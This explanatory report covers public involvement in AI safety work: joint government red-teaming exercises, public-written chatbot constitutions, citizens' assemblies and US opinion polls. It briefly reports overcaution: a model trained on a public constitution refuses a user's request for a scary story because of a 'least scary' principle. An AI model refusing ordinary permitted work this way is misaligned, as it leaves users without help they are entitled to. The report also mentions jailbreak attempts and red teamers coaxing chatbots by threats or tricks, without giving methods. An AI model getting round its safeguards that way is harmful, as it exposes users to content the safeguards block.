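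### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have also tested models together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Union tested two models in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. The prompts were a fixed set, so the testing was less open-ended than most red teaming, although some prompts were attempted jailbreaks.

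Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where English did worse. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The results are only indicative, since most languages had few raters and the analysis used a single run of each test.

Human raters who knew the languages caught errors that an AI judge missed. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair, and the model gave practical advice and a warning about the law. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human rater thought the model was encouraging the test. The AI judge disagreed with human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones.

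Evaluators sometimes needed to know the relevant laws and culture as well as the language. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Vij and colleagues offer developers general lessons, but identify the models only as "A" and "B" when reporting results. Outsiders therefore can't tell which developer had more to fix, or check whether it fixed the problems.

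A later exercise tested AI agents in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran variations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. These tasks brought risks that concerned Kenyans into the evaluation, but there is no record of Kenya running any models. Canada did not run any, so the division of work was not simply between rich and poor countries.

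The automated scoring in that July 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and the Kenyans who assessed the Kiswahili answers did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues can't show that this caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had little power to correct the system. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found no documented access to a model before its release in any of them. Evidence that arrives after release can still lead to repairs, but it is too late to inform the decision to release. They found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025.

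### Is red teaming theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to "security theater" when companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk. They examined six exercises, including the DEF CON event and tests of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

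A company can reasonably release a model after red teaming finds a problem if it fixes the problem first. More seriously, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed it. They also point out that employees may hesitate to recommend stopping a release, and that outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to stop it.

Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with little time tended to focus on harms that were easy to produce, and the DEF CON figures suggest the same. Adding more people does not fix this if they all attempt the easiest task. Organisers could tell each person which rule to attack, as STAR did, or give a varied crowd much more time, which none of the six exercises tried.

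Specialists share some of these doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current methods work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

The criticism that red teaming is theatre applies more to the follow-up than to the testing itself. In every case that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that outsiders' findings can have consequences when they concern a named model and someone has the power to stop access to it. The public exercises had no comparable arrangement.

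Another view is that public events can be worthwhile even if they don't improve a model. Researchers who observed the DEF CON event and interviewed 28 people involved in red teaming call the temporary groups that form around such events "experimental publics". These groups can give developers information, but they can also help people learn about AI, discuss what counts as harm, and demand answers from companies.

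The interviews support this only in part. Some participants valued what they had learned, but a community college student worried that the companies were mainly collecting useful data. A participant in an event for the Black community in Tulsa, Oklahoma, thought the event had overwhelmed beginners. Teaching people about AI is a good reason to hold an event, but a company shouldn't present attendance as evidence that its model is safe.

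### The people who read the material

Red teamers have to provoke disturbing answers, which raters then read. The STAR instructions told some participants that they might beg, threaten or trick the chatbot, and warned them the task could feel uncomfortable. About a third of participants reported having anxiety, and 16% depression.

Weidinger and colleagues included rest periods and ways to opt out, and paid people for their time so that they had no reason to rush. The work was also brief, averaging about seven hours for each red teamer and six for each rater. They did not measure whether the work harmed anyone, and we can learn little from short sessions about people who do such work full time. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health.

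Demographic matching makes this problem worse for some people, because Black raters and women read the abuse aimed at their own groups. A company may have good reason to ask this of them for hate speech, where matching made a measurable difference. The case is weaker for stereotypes, based on STAR's evidence, and weaker still for attacks, where outsiders succeeded about as often as group members. AI judges could spare people some of the reading, but mostly in clear cases, because they often missed harmful advice that came with a warning.

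### Where specialists matter more

Wide participation helps least when participants cannot tell whether an attack has succeeded. People without training in biology may flag useless answers about pathogens as dangerous and overlook answers that are dangerous. Letting a crowd attempt such tests would also spread any dangerous information it uncovered.

Feffer and colleagues found that expert teams typically had more time than crowds and sometimes had access to models without the usual safeguards. These advantages would be hard to extend safely to thousands of people. Anthropic withheld the details of its findings from one exercise on national security risks because they were too sensitive.

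Teams of specialists still need some variety. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English, particularly those with less training data. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A team of excellent biologists who test only in English could therefore miss a serious failure. Adding a biologist who speaks Kiswahili would probably help more than adding a hundred members of the public.

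Outsiders can contribute more to red teaming for cyber risk than for biological risk. A tester can often check whether a cyberattack works by running it on an isolated computer, but nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen in the same way. A talented amateur can therefore prove that a security flaw is real without a formal qualification.

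## Trials in which the public sets rules for AI systems

Raters and red teamers usually work from a safety policy that someone else wrote. A few AI companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be, and some political theorists want to go further and give the question to assemblies of people chosen by lot.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, or "constitution", and learns to prefer the answers that fit them best. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in 2023 to get one from the public instead.

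A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had tended to submit spam in a pilot. The sample therefore represented Americans who were already following AI.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

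Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they had voted. (These numbers add up to more than the 1,002 people who reportedly took part.) The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723, a cut-off that gave the public constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's. Two invented statements with almost the same overall support show how the rule works:

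| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 99% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | Dropped |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the smaller opinion group could block a statement that most participants liked. But the formula protects only minorities that the software detects from their votes. Suppose that Black participants made up 13% of each opinion group, and that all of them rejected a statement everyone else accepted. The score would be 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76, and the statement would go into the constitution. Nobody would have noticed the racial split, because the process did not record participants' race.

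Some statements failed because few participants supported them, including "AI should be an ordained minister" and a proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others divided the two groups. Participants could not agree on whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, so the constitution does not mention the issue. It also leaves out the organisers' suggestion that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

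About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic's version had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, while the American public's version had none. Participants could, however, vote on a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives.

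Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. One test checked whether the models fell back on stereotypes when they had too little information to answer a question. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and language. Human raters slightly preferred one model for safety, but the paper's text and table conflict on which. The preferred model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons.

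The bias result is encouraging, but it compares only two documents, so it can't show whether the difference came from who wrote them. An Anthropic employee could also have written a principle about disability, and a second group of 1,002 Americans might have produced a constitution that worked less well. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the models followed their principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow individual principles.

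Principles that sound harmless can also have effects that voters did not consider. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote the story.

The instructions had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic made the final decisions on everything else. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from Claude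 and a few outside experts but not from the public.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since prototyped a way for any group to write a constitution for an open-source model, according to its post *Community Models*. The group would not need a company's permission to use its rules, but the rules would apply only to its own model.

### Small groups instead of a cross-section

Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) looked for people who would mostly be outvoted in a national sample. It recruited 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and 9 Latino people. Each community had two 90-minute video discussions of four to six people each.

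The participants discussed whether a chatbot's replies were appropriate. Experts on abuse against each community had suggested themes, and one chatbot had provoked another into producing conversations on those themes. The researchers had then picked borderline cases. After the discussions, two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, when someone said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. Other specialists checked that the rules matched the comments, but the participants did not vote on the final list of 38 rules.

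Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the ones that developers had written for three chatbots. The table shows what share of each list fell into some of their categories:

| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming people | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
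| Defer to humans and not seek power | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these differences probably come from the conversations the participants saw. These were about stereotypes and insults, so the participants had no occasion to ask for rules against an AI seeking power. The zero in the bottom row is therefore weak evidence that they don't worry about this. Comparisons between the communities have the same problem, because each community discussed different conversations.

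In the discussions, participants raised details that a vote would miss. In one conversation, the chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored the worse services that states provide to Black schools. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour.

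DeepMind did not train a model on the rules as part of the study, and Bergman and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such rules reduce harm better than developers' own rules. They also think experts may sometimes need to overrule a community whose preferences conflict with human rights.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team had a chatbot interview people about their values. Another let people spread voting tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt.

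OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that a team called Collective Dialogues produced guidelines with over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to limit which questions an AI assistant answers, and the majority outvoted them. Some teams found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler had trouble because speech-recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages.

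The grants did not oblige OpenAI to adopt anything, but the company did set up a "collective alignment" team to continue the work. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critique of the programme, concludes that participation in AI need not, and perhaps should not, happen through AI companies alone.

The new team's first large trial concerned the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They varied in race, age, gender and education, but all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec.

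OpenAI then used its GPT-5 Thinking model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50%. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

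OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher saw that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated system did not. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

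OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences for tailored political content and erotica for adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political content. Participants had judged one answer at a time, so they had no reason to think about what would happen if a chatbot wrote persuasive political messages for millions of people. A better trial would have described that problem to them and asked again.

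*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for good answers, collected in the same trial and in many cases written by the participants themselves. The dataset comes in a full version, which keeps criteria that conflict, and a short version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the chatbot to leave out religious commentary, while another wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short version's criteria for this prompt do not mention Islam.

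Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". In a follow-up with 982 people, the short and full versions predicted participants' preferences about equally well, and both were right a little over 60% of the time. The missing criteria may still be important, because leaving out a minority's views barely changes how well the criteria predict the typical participant's preferences.

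### Discussion groups, with and without an AI mediator

Meta has gone furthest in getting people to talk to one another. Landemore describes a 2022 forum that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

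These forums measured what people thought after discussion, which is usually a better guide to their considered views than a quick poll. But they combined the answers as a survey does, and Meta decided what to do with the results. Landemore calls them "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Google DeepMind tested whether AI could combine people's opinions into a single statement. More than 5,000 people in Britain gave their opinions on public policy in small groups. A language model called the Habermas Machine drafted several statements for each group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one with broad predicted support. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the model revised it.

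Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants, so the experiment does not show that the model would outperform a professional mediator. The best statements respected the majority's position while including dissenters' views, which a simple vote does not do. But the groups were not setting rules for AI, and no company or government had agreed to act on what they wrote.

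If developers used such a system to write their own rules, its biases would matter more. Landemore cites a comparison in which *The Economist* set the values of 25 AI models against surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives its members much more time and information than any of these trials did. It combines sortition with deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines sortition as the random selection of a representative group and deliberation as reasoned debate about common concerns.

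An assembly's organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, most of whom decline. They then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, using quotas to match the members to the population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region, which is called stratification. Without it, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no member in about 37% of assemblies of 100 people.

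Organisers can set a quota for ethnicity only where they have population figures to base it on. This is routine in Britain but difficult in France, where the census does not record race. Separate quotas for gender and ethnicity also do not guarantee places for intersectional groups, so an assembly could have the right number of women and the right number of Black members but no Black women. No quota corrects for the possibility that volunteers are more interested in politics, or more trusting, than people who ignore the invitation.

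Members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts and campaigners with opposing views, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. The authority that set up the assembly then decides what to do with the recommendations. In France, 150 people met over about nine months in 2019 and 2020 to recommend ways of cutting carbon emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. Ireland's assembly had more effect when it recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, because the government held a referendum and voters approved the change.

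### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore had called for such assemblies on AI before. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the general case for them. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, or to add such an assembly to the board. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a global assembly then being set up for climate policy could address AI.

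In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that they wanted to slow down, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed an assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that no company can safely slow down alone, because American companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. The companies use the race with China as their main argument against regulation, so ending that race would remove their best excuse.

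Landemore and Tang think such races are more like a "stag hunt", named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare them to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag would escape. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that somebody else will.

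Made-up numbers show what this implies for an AI company with one rival. Each number is how good the result is for the company:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| The company races | 9 | 4 |

If the company is sure that its rival will slow down, it should slow down too, because 10 is better than 9. If it has doubts, racing is safer. With these numbers, it should slow down only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same. If it has four independent rivals and a single defection would ruin the agreement, it needs to be about 95% confident in each.

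Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Each must be able to see that the others are keeping to the agreed pace, which requires a way to check and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators, who could do the checking, the kind of access employees have. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' limits will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

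The argument depends on the 9 in the table being lower than the 10. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 15 but carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, so its expected value is 9. If the company thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 20%, the value rises to 12, and it should race even if it is certain its rival will slow down. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness is no longer enough. Some people at AI companies surely expect the risk to be low or the prize to be enormous. An assembly might still help, but through coercion, by persuading governments to punish companies that race.

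It is also unclear whether the American and Chinese governments would trust the assembly. If 1,000 seats mirrored the world's population, about 170 members would be Chinese and about 40 American. Organisers could hardly hold a lottery in China without the government's permission, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with the government. Citizens could decide what pace was acceptable, but they would depend on technical evaluators to tell them what the companies were doing.

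### A faster plan and a slower campaign

A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a three-stage plan. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, producing a draft global constitution within months. People would then discuss and revise it online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. Landemore argues that large consultations can be quick, noting that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

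The first stage of that plan lets AI companies ask the questions and summarise the answers, while the September proposal calls for an assembly independent of them. Landemore recognises the danger of giving companies this power. Using several companies' models would help by leaving a record of where the models disagree, but a handful of companies would still control the process. People who don't use chatbots would also be missing from the first draft.

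The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its temporary secretariat. The campaign wants a global dialogue and also wants local communities to hold their own assemblies. In an *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), Connected by Data had already considered a network of local discussions with a common format, and a body that would pay existing assemblies to discuss AI. For instance, a standing assembly on climate change could examine AI's effect on the environment.

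In July 2026 the campaign launched a report at events in Geneva and sent recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This approach is slower than a global assembly that sets the pace of AI, but a village or a trade union could use the toolkit without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

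### Who gets lost in a small sample

A random sample of 1,000 people is usually enough to learn what the majority thinks in a country of 340 million. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points and hardly depends on the country's size. For a group that makes up 1% of the sample, the margin is about 31 points, because the group has only ten members. Larger samples therefore matter more for learning what minorities think than what the majority thinks.

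STELA's groups were far too small to measure how common an opinion was, but they could still reveal concerns. If one in ten African Americans has noticed a particular problem, a random group of 11 has a 69% chance of including someone who has. If only one in 50 has noticed it, the chance is 20%. A developer could reasonably use small groups to find problems and a large sample to learn how many people care about them.

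### Framing and consensus

Organisers influence the result through the questions they choose. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers wrote 21 statements, and at least nine of them appear, alone or merged with others, in the public's 75 principles. A little under half of all the statements passed, so this isn't evidence that people simply copied the organisers. The organisers had more influence by limiting the subject to how a chatbot should behave, which ruled out principles requiring Anthropic to delay a model or let an outsider inspect it.

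Some remedies take little effort. STELA asked first-round participants what was missing and used their answers to choose material for the second round. A citizens' assembly can let opposing sides pick some of the witnesses. Neither remedy gives participants much control if the company has already decided which subjects are open to discussion.

Seeking consensus can also leave out the most important disagreements. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest and kind, so a process that rewards agreement will produce many such principles and few about how to choose between free speech and protection from abuse. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Generative Social Choice, instead produced a short list of positions that represented the range of opinion. Assemblies can also preserve disagreement by publishing minority reports. A developer would still have to choose one default, but it would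 know who disagreed with that choice.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

On Arnstein's ladder of participation, all the company trials sit on the rungs where people give advice and officials decide. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warns that online platforms can engage people without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to acting on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework for judging how far an AI organisation has moved towards democratic decisions, which would make it harder to present a survey as sharing power with the public.

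Landemore replies that a global constitution could gain force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and violating it can damage a country's reputation. Landemore also suggests excluding countries that refuse to take part from joint safety research and favourable deals on computer chips. These penalties could work, but powerful governments would have to impose them, and those most able to do so are in the AI race themselves.

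Making every result binding would create other problems. The public constitution would have stopped Claude from telling scary stories, and OpenAI's participants had not considered mass political persuasion. A binding vote would also give companies and governments a stronger reason to manipulate the questions. Requiring companies to answer each recommendation publicly, and to return to the participants with any objection, would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI has done part of this by publishing which proposals it did and didn't accept. However, participants would still have no way to overrule an answer they found unconvincing.

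### Too slow for AI?

If an assembly as long as the French one had begun when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it would still be meeting now, two versions of the model later. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay, argues that panels can reconvene very quickly, but that helps only after members have learned the subject in a slower first meeting.

A more convincing reply is to give assemblies only questions that change slowly, and not technical tasks such as diagnosing a jailbreak. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that slowness is an advantage for this job. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) divides the work similarly for chatbots' answers about mental health, with the public setting the goals and experts writing the rules to achieve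 them.

Even values may change quickly. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions about AI changed frequently, sometimes from one day to the next. Some of these changes may come from careless answers, but some are probably sensible responses to new products and information. In the Collective Dialogues trial, about 85% of participants supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy as AI's abilities grew. Even a large consultation can't provide those updates if it is held only once.

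## Surveys of who people want to decide

In most of the company trials, members of the public said how a chatbot should behave, but pollsters can ask who should write the rules. A poll can reach a cross-section of a country in a few days, but respondents answer within minutes and, unlike members of a citizens' assembly, hear no evidence first. Most of the polls from 2025 and 2026 come from the United States.

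### Different jobs for different people

In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security. More than half (54%) said the government should write them, and 53% said companies should write a shared set together, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company write its own. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release.

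Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 American adults in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. People therefore seem to want experts to provide the information and the government to have the power to stop a release. The American scheme is voluntary, so developers can refuse both the review and a government block.

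In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Many people don't have much confidence in the government either, even though they evidently want it to have powers over AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

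Two surveys suggest that many Americans favor regulators outside ordinary politics. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate it. Neither result shows who should appoint the experts, or whether they should resemble the population.

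*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll, in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. It is easy to choose the public over billionaires, but the same voters might have preferred scientists or a regulator to the public. "The public should decide" could also mean anything from electing Congress to sitting on a citizens' assembly.

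People are less sure which level of government should lead on regulating AI. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 US citizens whether it should be the federal government or the states. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

### The 86% who want independent standards

The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports that 86% of Americans support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% oppose it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

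Support is so lopsided that the margin of error is too small to matter. The question also mentions a drawback, which makes the result more persuasive than a poll asking whether people would like AI to be safer. But "independent" could mean independent of the company being tested, of the whole industry, or of the government too. People who want a federal licensing agency and people who want a private engineering body could both say yes.

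The question also left out competition with China, which opponents of regulation usually raise. In the same poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, so some respondents must have endorsed both aims. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) asked 2,702 registered voters in April to choose between the two, and a majority still preferred stricter regulation. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a wider gap in a Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

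Support for regulation in general is also broad. Navigator found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. In the Annenberg centre's surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% in the spring of 2026 to 68% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

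### Slow down, pause or stop?

Support for a pause depends much more on how pollsters ask about it:

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | One of four paces of development | 30% would stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
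| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* offered no middle option, so people who only wanted to slow down had a reason to favour the pause. Quinnipiac did offer a middle option, and more people chose it than chose to stop. Verasight also introduced the pause as something "some experts have proposed", which may have made it sound more respectable. The results are compatible. Perhaps a third of Americans want a halt, and many others would accept one if the alternative were carrying on as before.

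Campaigners can therefore find an accurate figure to support almost any headline. Adding Quinnipiac's two groups together gives 77% who want to slow or stop AI. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Trump's most committed supporters, by contrast, leaned towards continuing, with nearly 55% wanting companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations and 27% favouring a pause.

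### Race and ethnicity in the polls

Pollsters publish much less about race than about party. Quinnipiac's March tables on concern about AI and trust in its answers break down results by party, sex, education, age and income, but not by race. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses only three groups, Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and "other", so Black and Asian Americans are counted together. The Fox News poll found that White voters were more likely than "nonwhite" voters to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. This is a reason not to assume that minorities are always more worried about AI, but it doesn't show which minorities are less worried.

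Even where the columns exist, they often contain few people. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) comes from an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, with an overall margin of error of 4.2 points. If weighting affects every group equally, the margins for each group are roughly these:

| Group | Respondents | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| White | 702 | 5 points |
| Black | 185 | 10 points |
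| Asian or other | 65 | 17 points |
| Hispanic | 55 | 18 points |

If 60% of the Hispanic respondents supported a rule, the true figure could plausibly be from 42% to 78%. A gap between Hispanic and White voters would have to be about 19 points to be clearly more than chance, and the differences between ethnic groups in the rating experiments were mostly much smaller. Larger polls have smaller margins of error. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and a group making up 12% of such a sample would have a margin of about 5 points.

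Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also comes closest to asking whether people think AI's designers listen to everyone. In 2024, Pew asked about 1,000 AI experts in the United States how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. Of these experts, 75% thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men, and 44% for women. Roughly three-quarters thought so for White adults, half for Asian adults, and about a quarter for Black or Hispanic adults.

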